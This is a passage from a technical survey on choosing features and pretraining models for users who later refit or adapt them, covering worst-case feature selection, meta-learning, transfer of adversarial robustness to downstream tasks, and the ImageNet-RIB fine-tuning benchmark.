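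This method suits an online shop choosing which items to cache, but not a device with soldered sensors. It fits awkwardly even with a questionnaire that a clinic could change every month, because it assumes that the developer eventually learns the user's whole function, including the value of items left out of the set. A clinic can't know how much the answers to a question would have helped if it never asked that question.

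### Selecting features for the worst listed population

Swaroop and colleagues give up guarantees of this kind and work directly on the two-stage objective. They look for the set of exactly k features that gives the lowest worst-case error across a list of known populations after refitting. Finding the best k features is NP-hard even with one population and linear models, so they replace each yes-or-no decision about including a feature with a continuous variable that an optimizer can adjust gradually.

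Multiplying a reading by 1 includes it and multiplying it by 0 excludes it, but a factor in between does not partly include it, because the model can undo the scaling. If the developer multiplies a reading by 0.1, the model can multiply its coefficient by 10, so no information is lost unless the factor is exactly zero.

Noise is harder to undo. Swaroop and colleagues add random noise with variance αⱼ to feature j, so that αⱼ = 0 leaves the reading intact and a very large αⱼ makes it worthless. The two users whose outputs were 2X₁ + X₂ and −2X₁ + X₂ show how this works. If the readings follow normal distributions and each user has the best possible model for the noisy readings, both users have the same expected error:

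> 4α₁ / (1 + α₁) + α₂ / (1 + α₂)

The opposite signs don't affect the error, because each user fits a separate model. With α₁ = α₂ = 1 the error is 2.5, and a small cut in the noise on X₁ lowers it four times as much as the same cut on X₂. Removing all the noise from X₁ and swamping X₂ with noise gives an error of 1, and the reverse gives 4. Both match the errors of the one-sensor devices.

In general there is no such formula, and retraining every population's model each time a dial moves would be very slow. Swaroop and colleagues avoid it by assuming that each population will have the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest error any model could reach on the noisy readings Z. For squared error, that predictor is the average output given Z. Its error splits into two parts:

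> E[Var(Y | Z)] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[Var(μ(X) | Z)]

Here μ(X) is the average output given the clean readings. The first part is the error that remains even with every feature, so the dials can't change it. The second part is the uncertainty about μ(X) that the noise creates. The developer can therefore fit μ only once for each population, with any kind of model.

What remains is to estimate μ(X) from noisy readings z. The method takes a weighted average of μ over the population's records, where record i has a weight proportional to

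> exp( −½ Σ (xᵢⱼ − zⱼ)² / αⱼ )

with the sum running over the features j. A record gets a large weight if its true readings could easily have produced z. For a feature with little noise, even a small mismatch rules a record out. For a very noisy feature, mismatches hardly count. This expression is smooth in the noise levels, so an ordinary gradient method can adjust them step by step, each time for the population that is currently worst off. At the end, the developer keeps the k features with the least noise.

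Assuming the best possible model is reasonable for a health system that will collect thousands of new answers after choosing its questionnaire, but a user with fifty labelled records might do better with fewer or simpler features.

To simplify the calculation, Swaroop and colleagues drop terms that don't depend on the noise. These terms can differ between populations, so dropping them can change which population the method identifies as the worst off. Suppose a set of features explains 50 of 100 units of variance in one population and all of the 1 unit in another. Under the simplified objective, the second population counts as the worst off because the features explain only 1 unit there, even though no error remains. Standardising the outputs within each population removes the problem, and the errors reported for the first synthetic test are consistent with outputs standardised in this way.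 A developer using raw outputs would need to restore the dropped terms.

The second detail is the penalty that keeps the features' noise levels from all falling to zero. It is the reciprocal of the total noise, so adding a very large amount of noise to one useless feature makes the penalty small without reducing accuracy, even if the other features have almost no noise. After that, the only difference between a very useful feature and a slightly useful one is how fast its noise fell before training stopped, after 120 to 200 rounds.

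### Tests with known answers

The first synthetic test has three populations and 15 features, of which the last four do nothing:

- A: Y = 8X₀ + 6X₁ − 4X₂ + 3X₃ + 2X₄
- B: Y = −8X₀ − 6X₁ + 4X₂ − 3X₃ − 2X₄ + 8X₅ + 6X₆
- C: Y = 10X₇ + 8X₈ + 6X₉ − 5X₁₀

Each output also includes a little random noise. A and B share five features with all the signs reversed, so the effects of these features largely cancel out in a pooled linear model. The developer may keep five features. Swaroop and colleagues compared the features their method chose with those chosen by the lasso, by XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and by robust versions of both that give more weight to whichever population has the highest loss. They then trained a separate small neural network for each population on the chosen features. Always predicting the population's average would give an error of 1.

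| Selection method | Error, A | Error, B | Error, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.279 |
| Robust lasso | 0.507 | 0.289 | 0.276 |
| Robust XGBoost | 0.511 | 0.289 | 0.276 |
| Lasso | 1.009 | 0.574 | 0.108 |
| XGBoost | 1.014 | 0.570 | 0.131 |

In all three runs, the noise method kept X₀, X₁, X₅, X₇ and X₈. If the features are independent with equal variance, as the errors suggest, this is the best of the 3,003 possible sets for the worst-off population. The errors of the two robust baselines are consistent with a set that has X₆ instead of X₁. This swap makes no difference for population B, because both coefficients have size 6. But X₁ also helps with population A, where its coefficient has the opposite sign, and this benefit is hard to detect when training one model for everyone.

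Adding 35 more useless features eliminated the advantage. The best five features were still the same, but the noise method's error on B rose to 0.58, about what it would be without X₅ and X₆. The robust lasso's highest average error was 0.42, on A. The lasso's results varied a lot between runs, and its worst-off population may not have been the same each time, so the real gap between the two methods is probably smaller.

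The weighting of records may explain part of this failure. With 50 independent, standardised features and a noise variance of 1 on each, two records typically differ by a squared distance of about 100, so the wrong record typically gets a weight about e⁻⁵⁰ times that of the right one. The useless features therefore identify the record a noisy reading came from, and with it the value of μ, so noise on a useful feature seems to do no harm. With unlimited data, many records would match the reading and the useless features would no longer single one out, but thousands of records are far too few for this in 50 dimensions.

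In another synthetic test, ten of 50 features mattered, each for only one of three populations. With a budget of ten, the lasso, XGBoost and their robust versions all brought every population's error below 0.01. The noise method left one population with an error of 0.127, about the same as its 0.119 with a budget of five. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that this population's signals were the weakest. With a budget of five, even the ordinary lasso had a lower error for the worst-off population than the noise method, 0.47 against 0.60.

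The method did better when the outputs depended on squares, products and a sine wave. With eight of the 50 features selected, its highest error was 0.012, compared with at least 0.41 for both versions of the lasso. But XGBoost, with no robustness built in, had a highest error of 0.020, and the two methods were practically level when the populations' models were random forests instead of neural networks. Most of the gain came from handling nonlinear relationships, which XGBoost can also do.

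### Census data from three states and two sexes

In the first test on real data, Swaroop and colleagues predicted household income in California, Florida and New York from the 2018 American Community Survey. They used 5% of each state's records and kept seven of the 18 features. The table gives R², the share of the variation in income that each state's own model explained, averaged over five runs. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

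| Selection method | California | Florida | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| Robust lasso | 0.758 | 0.688 | 0.766 |
| Lasso | 0.433 | 0.359 | 0.373 |
| XGBoost | 0.050 | −0.052 | −0.069 |
| Robust XGBoost | 0.020 | −0.049 | −0.099 |

The gap is huge, but an R² of 0.98 is odd because income is normally hard to predict. It suggests that some of the 18 columns nearly duplicated household income, as another income total would. If so, the test mainly measured which methods found those columns. It's also strange that XGBoost, a strong method on census tables, picked seven columns with almost no predictive value.

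Swaroop and colleagues had already narrowed the data to these 18 columns by ranking a larger set with one random forest on the pooled data from all three states. A developer who copied this step could discard a feature that matters in only one state before applying the robust method. There are only 31,824 ways to choose seven of 18 columns, so an exhaustive search was probably feasible and could have shown how close each method came to the best set.

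The second test used the Adult dataset of older census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The populations were women and men, and the limit was five of the 44 columns. The method's accuracy was 91.8% for women and 78.6% for men, compared with 90.4% and 72.0% for the best baselines. On log loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence, XGBoost did slightly better than the method for women (0.279 against 0.300).

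Swaroop and colleagues used a tenth of the data here and set most of it aside for selection and training, which left about 380 people to test on in each of three runs. The difference for women therefore amounts to a handful of people. The difference for men is more convincing. Five columns are also not the same as five questions, because the 44 columns come from splitting answers such as occupation into one column per category. A clinic or census office that needs a single occupation column has to ask the whole question, which also gives it all the other occupation columns. A developer should therefore limit the number of questions or sensors, not the number of columns.

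All these tests used new people from the same populations used to select the features. The objective is a maximum over a list of populations, so it gives no guarantee for anyone outside them. Safe-DRFS covers unlisted users, but so far only for very small shifts. A developer with records from several sites can at least leave out each site in turn, select features using the others, and check performance on the omitted site after refitting.

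### Features that work differently in different places

Many researchers on distribution shift would reject X₁ in the two-user example because its relation to the output reverses between users. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that relies on home ownership. In one region, home ownership may go with fewer defaults because of local economic conditions. A lender that uses the model in another region then makes bad loans.

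Their method looks for features that predict well and equally well everywhere. It scores a set of features by

> average loss over environments + λ · variance of the loss between environments

and searches for sets with low scores. A generative model, trained on candidate sets from several simpler methods, steers the search towards plausible combinations. The search runs many times, and the developer keeps the k features that turn up most often. The candidate sets also favour features that pass, or nearly pass, a test of invariance, meaning that the output has the same distribution given those features in every environment.

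The method performed best on all 12 public datasets with artificially created shifts, mostly by modest margins. On a German credit dataset, its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.725, against 0.712 for the next best method. The margin was larger on a dataset of human activity recorded by sensors, where the scores were 0.984 and 0.835.

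Malarkkan and colleagues tested every set of features with one model, trained on pooled data and never changed for the new environment, so their results don't settle which features a developer should choose when users will refit. Dropping home ownership is sensible if the model stays fixed, but a lender who refits would lose a useful feature.

The selection score is better suited than the invariance test to users who refit, because it gives each environment its own small predictor. In the two-user example, the score favours X₁, which leaves both users with the same low error after refitting. The invariance test and a pooled model both favour X₂. A developer has to decide whether to select features for users who will refit, because a score that assumes refitting can pick features that fail in a shared model.

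The variance term alone can also lead the developer to choose a worse set of features. Suppose one set leaves both users with an error of 4, and another leaves them with 4 and 1. Nobody is worse off with the second set. But with λ = 1 the first scores 4 and the second scores 2.5 + 2.25 = 4.75, so the developer would withhold an improvement from one user because the other doesn't share it. A worst-case objective would rate the two sets equal, which isn't ideal either but is better than preferring the first.

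Stable features are the better choice for users who will not refit the model, who have too few labels to refit it well, or whose conditions will change again soon after they refit it. For other users, the case for removing unstable features is weak.

### Letting each site decide without labels

Some users can't refit because they have no labels, but they do have plenty of unlabelled readings. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, let such a site choose which of its features to use. They start from a case in which an unstable feature is valuable. The output depends on a measured cause C and a hidden cause H, and a third variable X is a proxy, a stand-in that carries indirect information about H:

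> Y = H + C + noise, X = H − C + noise

All the causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. Suppose the developer fits shared models where nothing disturbs X, and a site's X sensor then becomes noisier. The expected errors follow from the equations:

| Extra noise variance in X | Shared model without X | Shared model with X | Model with X, refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
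| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 1.90 |

Having X never hurts a site that refits, but a site with a fixed model should stop using X once the extra noise variance passes 2. The site can detect this without labels, because the readings of X become more spread out while those of C don't.

Zuo and Wang's algorithm learns this kind of rule from data. It fits one shared model for each set of features on data pooled from many training environments, then records how well each model does in each environment. Finally, it trains a selector to pick the model likely to do best in an environment, using only a summary of that environment's unlabelled readings, such as their spreads and correlations. Because the selector only chooses among a few finished models, it doesn't need a great many training environments, but the proxy must have failed in some of them.

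Unlabelled data cannot always show whether to keep X. If the extra variance of 8 is in the hidden cause H instead of the sensor, the readings of C and X have exactly the same distribution as before, but X is now much more useful. The shared model with X still has an error of 3.5, while the one without it has an error of 10. The right decision is now to keep X, whereas in the earlier case it was to drop it. Only labels, or knowledge of what is likely to go wrong at a site, can distinguish the two cases.

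The gains were small on real data. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington from four weather readings, treating each of 730 days as an environment. The average squared error was 33.8 with their method and 35.1 with ordinary regression on all four readings. A method that uses only invariant features found none, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. Strict stability rules can therefore leave a developer with no features to build on. A more flexible model, in which every coefficient varies with the summary of the day's weather, had the lowest error, 30.4.

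The flexible model was riskier on census data, where each state was an environment and the task was to predict personal income. Both adaptive methods were within half a percent of ordinary regression when they used a learned summary of each state. With a simple fixed summary, the flexible model had an error of 24.1 on Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. Ordinary regression had an error of 0.78 there, and Zuo and Wang's method had 0.89. A selector that can only choose among or average finished models can't make an error that large.

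The method does not reduce the hardware a device maker needs. It requires measurements of every candidate feature at each site to determine which to ignore, so the maker still has to build in the proxy sensor and must have seen it fail somewhere before release.

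## Theory of what a shared backbone passes on to adapted models

Users can change a backbone's weights, which makes it harder to prove anything about their models than about models built on a fixed set of sensors. Theorems about adapted models therefore restrict the adaptation, for instance to one training step or a new last layer, and apply only to users who stay within that restriction.

### Choosing a starting point by its loss after adaptation

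Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In MAML, the method that Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, the developer looks for initial weights θ that work well once a user has adapted them. In the simplest version, a user with loss Lᵢ takes one gradient step of size α, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The developer minimises the total loss after that step:

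> min over θ: Σ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

The gradient step replaces the inner "min" in the two-stage objective. During training, the developer simulates the user on practice tasks, taking the step with a few examples and measuring the loss on new ones. To improve θ, the developer differentiates through the user's step, which requires second derivatives.

For example, suppose the two users with outputs 2X₁ + X₂ (user A) and −2X₁ + X₂ (user B) have a device with only sensor X₁. The developer ships it with a starting coefficient b, and B's readings have variance 1/4 instead of 1. A's error is then (2 − b)² + 1, and B's is (2 + b)²/4 + 1. With α = 0.5 and exact gradients, one step moves A's coefficient all the way to its best value, but moves B's only a quarter of the way.

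| What the developer minimises | b | Errors as released (A, B) | Errors after one step (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error as released | 1.2 | 1.64, 3.56 | 1, 2.44 |
| Worst error as released | 0.67 | 2.78, 2.78 | 1, 2 |
| Average error after one step | −2 | 17, 1 | 1, 1 |

The starting point with the highest error at release is the best one after adaptation. User A can recover from any starting point in one step, so the developer should choose the one user B needs. But if A never takes that step, A's error stays at 17.

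MAML adds up the losses, so a rare kind of user has little influence on θ. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, replaced the sum with a maximum:

> min over θ, max over i: Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

Suppose nine users have coefficient 2 and a tenth has −2, all with variance 1, and α is 0.25. MAML starts at b = 1.6, which leaves the nine with an error of 1.04 and the tenth with an error of 4.24. The worst-task version starts at 0 and leaves everyone with an error of 2. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the developer cares about the tenth user.

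The algorithm starts by giving every task equal weight. In each round it samples some tasks, takes a step in θ to lower their weighted loss, and shifts weight towards tasks with high losses. If the loss after adaptation is convex in θ, the gap to the best solution shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate. Convexity is a demanding condition, because a user's loss that is convex before the gradient step may not be convex after it. For deep networks, Collins and colleagues prove only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to θ no longer help.

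Their guarantee for new users covers any mixture of the training tasks. Each task is a distribution over small learning problems, so a new user has to face the same kinds of problem as the training users, in different proportions. The guarantee therefore covers someone who meets A's problem on some days and B's on others, but not someone with a coefficient of 0, even though 0 lies between −2 and 2.

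### Pretraining for the hardest task

Simulating every user's adaptation is expensive for a large backbone. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Robust Pre-Training for Worst-Case Downstream Adaptation*, leave the simulation out and minimise the worst loss over T upstream tasks, the exercises on which the developer pretrains:

> min over θ, max over t: E[ℓₜ(θ, z)]

Here z is the data and ℓₜ is the loss on task t. This is the criterion in the second row of the table, so it can fail to select the best starting point for users who will adapt.

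Each training step follows a weighted average of the tasks' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(*a* × loss). If three tasks have losses of 1, 2 and 3 and *a* = 1, the hardest gets 67% of the weight and the easiest 9%. For convex losses, Wang and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√K after K steps, as long as *a* keeps growing. In their experiments, they mostly kept *a* at 1. When *a* is fixed, training minimises a smooth approximation of the maximum loss, and for T tasks the worst-case loss can end up to log(T)/*a* above its minimum. With nine tasks and *a* = 1, that gap can be about 2.2, so the experiments tested a compromise between average and worst-case training.

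Their main theorem concerns N, the number of labelled examples needed for the hardest downstream task:

> N ≤ (8dB²/ε²) · log(1 + (16L/ε) · √(2M/μ)) + (8B²/ε²) · log(2/δ)

M is the highest expected loss of the released weights on any downstream task, d is the number of weights, and B is the largest possible loss. L is an upper bound on how steep the losses are, and μ is their minimum curvature. With N examples, the user's loss is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

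The theorem covers users who retrain every weight, but only if the losses are strongly convex, and the losses of deep networks are not. It also assumes that each upstream task has a perfect solution and that every downstream loss is a weighted average of the upstream losses, so only the proportions of the tasks are unknown in advance.

Under these assumptions, minimax pretraining gives the lowest possible M. An example adapted from Wang and colleagues (with a sign corrected) has one task with loss 100(θ − 1)² and a hundred with loss θ². Average training gives θ = 0.5 and M = 25, while minimax training gives θ = 10/11 and M = 0.83. But M appears under a square root inside a logarithm in the upper limit on N, so this thirtyfold reduction lowers the logarithm by at most 1.7. For a model with 110 million weights, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the factor multiplying the logarithm is 88 billion, far more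 examples than any user has. Reducing the upper limit on N also doesn't prove that users need fewer examples.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Wang and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model, to fill in missing words, with a separate task for each of nine parts of speech. They then fine-tuned it on eight language tests. With minimax weighting, scores were higher on seven tests and half a point lower on the eighth than in the same setup without it. The largest gain, from 54.4 to 61.4, was on judging whether sentences are grammatical, which had the lowest score without the weighting. That score is a correlation, while most of the others are accuracies, so this may not have been the hardest test.

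In a vision experiment with a small pretraining set, minimax weighting raised the score for labelling every pixel from 51.9 to 61.5, while accuracy at classifying whole images fell from 92.2% to 91.8%. With the much larger ImageNet-1K dataset, the pixel-labelling gain over another weighting method was only 1.2 points, so the choice of weighting may matter less when the developer has plenty of data.

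### What a frozen backbone guarantees under attack

Users can also face adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input, such as barely visible changes to an image's pixels, chosen to make the model fail. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer computes attacks on the current model at every training step and updates the model on the attacked inputs. This is slow. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which ordinary training took one hour and adversarial training took twenty. It would save a lot of time if the developer could do adversarial training once and every user inherited the resulting robustness.

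For users who do linear probing, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a limit on the damage:

> loss under attack − ordinary loss ≤ ‖W‖ · C₁ · S + C₂ · √(log(2/ρ) / 2n)

S, the backbone's adversarial sensitivity score, is the average over n inputs of the largest distance an allowed attack can move the backbone's output. ‖W‖ is the size of the user's last layer, which for the usual classification loss is the length of its longest row of weights. C₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the model's outputs, and equals 2 for that loss. C₂ is the largest possible loss. The final term accounts for having only n inputs, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − ρ. The proof relies on the fact that an attack reaches the last layer only through the backbone's output, and that a linear layer can magnify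 a change only in proportion to its weights.

The theorem applies to deep backbones and to tasks unknown to the developer, provided the user adapts the model only by linear probing. Calculating the score S requires inputs from the user's environment but no labels. One backbone, adversarially trained on ImageNet, had a score of 1.27 on ImageNet, 15.7 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. After linear probing, the models correctly classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 87% of clean Fashion-MNIST images, but only 16% and 0% under attack. A developer who tests robustness only on the pretraining data could miss this vulnerability.

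The bound leaves out the ordinary loss, so a backbone that produces the same output for every image has a perfect S of zero even though it is useless. The bound also depends on ‖W‖, which the user controls. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights in one test, ‖W‖ fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the extra loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. A developer could reasonably recommend such a penalty to users.

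In all six pairings of backbone and dataset, the bound held but was 12 to 55 times higher than the measured damage. Even these bounds are not strict guarantees, because the team estimated S with an attack that may not find the largest possible change.

A second theorem applies to individual inputs. An attack cannot change the predicted class if, for every other class, it moves the backbone's output by less than the prediction's margin over that class, scaled by the difference between the two classes' weights. In the tests, every image that met this condition withstood attack. But with a backbone pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, only 13% of CIFAR-10 images met the condition, while 42% withstood attack.

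Neither theorem gives a guarantee based on the released backbone alone once a user fine-tunes it. In the experiments, full fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy under attack and sometimes raised it. Fully fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 71% to 94% but cut accuracy under attack from 42% to 4%. Fully fine-tuning the ImageNet backbone on Fashion-MNIST raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 64%.

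Xing and colleagues propose an explanation for how robustness passes to a last layer trained on clean data. They analyse a network with one hidden layer, where each input contains only a few of many possible features. After ordinary training, a hidden unit may respond to several features, so a feature that is present can switch the unit on and let an attacker imitate the others. Adversarial training tends to produce units that each respond to a single feature, so units for absent features stay off.

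If every unit responds to just one feature, an attack of size ε raises the new user's loss by an amount of order ε√k, where k is roughly the number of features present. This holds for new tasks, but only if the backbone stays frozen and the inputs are built from the same features. The assumption about the units is slightly stronger than what Xing and colleagues prove, which is that training makes nearly all units respond to one feature.

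They tested the idea on ResNet-18, a much deeper network, by replacing its last layer:

| Pretraining | Training of the new last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |

Retraining the last layer of an ordinary backbone gives a user little protection against attacks, while a user who starts with a robust backbone gets most of the benefit without doing any adversarial training. Both stages used CIFAR-10, so the table doesn't test a new environment, although Xing and colleagues report similar results after pretraining on CIFAR-100.

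### Users who adapt a model through its prompt

Some users adapt a model through in-context learning, which leaves its weights unchanged. They put solved examples in the input of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the model uses them to answer a new query. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that robustness can carry over to unseen tasks through in-context learning.

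The proof concerns linear transformers, which have a simplified attention mechanism. Each task has two classes whose inputs form bell-shaped clouds around opposite points, and each user's clouds have a different random rotation. The user's N examples are clean, and the attacker alters only the query. If the developer adversarially pretrains on T such tasks, the error under attack exceeds the lowest that any classifier could achieve by an amount of order

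> 1/√T + 1/N

The developer's tasks and the user's examples therefore serve different purposes, and more of one may not make up for too few of the other. The model also needs at least as many layers as there are different variances among the directions that help separate the classes.

Ordinary pretraining leaves a gap whenever there are two or more such variances, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. The best robust classifier divides the mean by the variance plus a number τ, which grows with the strength of the attack. Suppose one direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.04. The ordinary weights are 1 and 5. With τ = 1 they become 0.5 and 0.19, because a small attack can reverse the second signal even though it normally varies little.

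Robustness can lower clean accuracy and increase the number of examples users need. The number needed to get within a given distance of the best possible error can grow with the square root of the input's dimension, where ordinary prediction needs just one. Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on image classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 24% to 62% and lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 75%.

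The unseen tasks in the theorem still closely resemble the training tasks. All users share the same means and variances before rotation, so the theorem does not cover a user whose sensor is noisier than any in pretraining. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best weights, which Kumano proves only for a two-layer version with most of its weights fixed.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, allow the mix of tasks itself to change. Their users predict a number and differ only by concept shift, which safe-DRFS excludes. For a deep transformer with frozen weights, they prove that

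> excess error ≤ 4R · √((χ² + 1) · E) + 2D

R is an upper limit on the size of the true outputs. E is how far the pretrained model falls short of the ideal predictor for the pretraining mix. D is that ideal predictor's average squared error on the new tasks, excluding noise. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new task mix is from the pretraining mix. If all of a user's tasks are of one type that made up 1% of pretraining, χ² + 1 is 100, so E has to be 100 times smaller to keep the first term unchanged. If that type never occurred in pretraining, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless.

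For any fixed limit on χ², the developer can make E as small as they like by using a large enough model and enough pretraining. The remaining term, D, shrinks as the user supplies more examples, and shrinks faster when the relation to be learned is smoother. Ma and colleagues show that, for moderate shifts, even a method designed with full knowledge of the new mix could not improve at a faster rate. In simulations with 30 examples per task, errors were similar with and without a shift.

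The theorem doesn't give the model size or the amount of pretraining required. It bounds only a user group's average error, so a user with an unusual task can have a larger error. Ma and colleagues note that fine-tuning may still help if the model is too small, the pretraining data too scarce, or the shift too large.

### Adding robustness around an untouched model

If the developer skipped adversarial training, a user may still be able to add some protection. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) put an auto-encoder in front of an unchanged foundation model (a large general-purpose backbone). An auto-encoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They train it on the user's images to rebuild each one accurately and to give clean and attacked versions of the same image similar compressed forms. The user then trains a new last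 layer on the foundation model's outputs.

Their theorem limits the extra loss under attack by

> M · √(2 − 2τ(ln(m + 1) − L))

L is the training loss that measures how well the compressed forms withstand attack, m is the number of other images used for comparison, and τ is a setting of that loss. M is an upper limit on how sharply the final prediction can change with the compressed form. The theorem allows any classification task and a deep, frozen model, but M must cover everything after the compression step, including the whole foundation model. If that model is very sensitive, M is huge and the guarantee is of little use.

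On CIFAR-10, the auto-encoder raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 1% to 40%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. In an easier test with two classes, it reached 80% under attack, or 87% when the last layer was also adversarially trained. Adversarially fine-tuning the whole foundation model reached 95% but took much more computation.

The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to trust because the protected model's accuracy was 40% under the simpler attack but 66% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that is normally harder to withstand. AutoAttack must therefore have missed many changes that would have fooled the model, and the simpler attack may have missed some too. Kumano points out that several defences that need little computation looked robust until researchers tried stronger attacks, so 40% is best treated as an upper limit.

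## Experiments on fine-tuning a released model

Theorems about frozen backbones don't apply when a user retrains every weight, so a developer who expects this has to measure by experiment how much of the backbone's robustness survives. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark to measure this, ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. Its eight related image datasets represent eight users' environments.

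### Adapting to one dataset and testing on seven others

ImageNet-1K is a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and the eight datasets are variations on it. One contains new photographs gathered to match the originals, and another contains photographs that earlier models often misclassified. The other six contain artistic renditions, black-and-white sketches, objects from unusual angles, computer-made cartoons, computer-made drawings, and images with altered contrast or other corruptions.

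Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one dataset, measured how its accuracy on the other seven had changed, and repeated this with each dataset in turn. The robustness improvement for dataset i is

> RIᵢ = (1/7) · Σ over j ≠ i of (accuracy on j after fine-tuning on i − accuracy on j before)

The mean robustness improvement (mRI) is the average of the eight scores. A score of −10 means that a model adapted to one set of conditions is, on average, 10 percentage points less accurate in the others.

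The main comparison used ViT-B/16, an image transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K (14 million images), an internal OpenAI dataset (400 million) or LAION-2B (two billion). Every model was also trained on ImageNet-1K before the benchmark began, so all of them had a last layer for the same classes. The table gives average accuracy on the datasets the user did not train on, which is the starting average plus the mRI.

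| Pretraining data | As released | After plain fine-tuning | After linear probing | After averaging four models' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 42.7% | 44.0% | 43.4% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet-21K | 57.8% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| OpenAI | 60.6% | 22.6% | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| LAION-2B | 61.5% | 23.4% | 59.5% | 43.6% |

The LAION-2B model is the most robust of the four as released. After plain fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights, it has an mRI of −38.1, compared with +1.3 for the ImageNet-1K model, and is about 21 points behind that model. With linear probing, the LAION-2B model loses only 2.0 points.

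A user could easily miss the damage from fine-tuning. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on ImageNet-1K's validation images, it classified 99.9% of those same images correctly. But its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 59.4% on new photographs gathered to match ImageNet, and from 55.4% to 23.4% on sketches. The loss on the matching photographs is more worrying because it would affect the user's own work. The driving model that Huang and colleagues tuned had likewise improved on recordings but got worse on the road.

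The mRI has three limitations. It excludes accuracy on the user's own dataset, so a user who did no training would score zero, better than every method Hwang and colleagues tried on the LAION-2B model. It is also an average, while robustness after adaptation concerns the worst case. The ImageNet-1K model's +1.3 combines a gain of 5.9 points after fine-tuning on corrupted images with a loss of 4.0 after fine-tuning on the hard photographs. Finally, some of the datasets are closely related (the renditions and the sketches share images), so gains on them may overstate how well a model would do on a new kind of data.

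### When the loss is large and when it is small

The size of the loss depends heavily on the optimiser and learning rate. The main runs used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model's mRI was −4.8 instead of −38.1. The LAION-2B and OpenAI models still had the lowest mRI scores. But a loss of 4.8 points leaves the LAION-2B model at about 56.7%, and the ImageNet-1K model would have to gain 14 points to match it. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about these two models depending on the optimiser and learning rate used in the test.

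The collapse appeared in models with contrastive pretraining, which teaches a model to match images with their captions. The supervised models, which learned from class labels, did not show it. Among contrastive models of one design, ViT-B/32, the loss grew with the amount of pretraining data:

| Pretraining images | Accuracy as released | Accuracy after plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 38.6% | 31.3% |
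| 400 million | 42.6% | 18.8% |
| 2 billion | 48.7% | 15.7% |

The effects of scale and training method are hard to separate here because no supervised model was pretrained on more than 14 million images. A supervised model pretrained on two billion images might collapse too. Two contrastive models pretrained on 12 and 15 million images lost only 7.1 and 2.6 points, but they started at just 21.4% and 15.3%, which left little room to fall.

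A small fine-tuning set is one of the main causes of accuracy loss after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B contrastive model on a few images per class from ImageNet-1K's own training set, and its accuracy fell both on ImageNet-1K and on the other datasets. Changing the learning rate or the number of training rounds didn't prevent this. Accuracy fell less with larger subsets. This is a problem for the two-stage arrangement, since users fine-tune a backbone because they have little data of their own.

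The worst case came from fine-tuning on a more specialised dataset, photographs of 196 kinds of car. The ImageNet-1K accuracy of the ViT-B/32 model pretrained on LAION-2B dropped from 66.6% to 6.8%, while that of the one pretrained on 100 million images dropped from 52.5% to 43.9%. This loss may not matter to a car dealer, but it would matter a great deal to a developer whose product uses one backbone for several functions.

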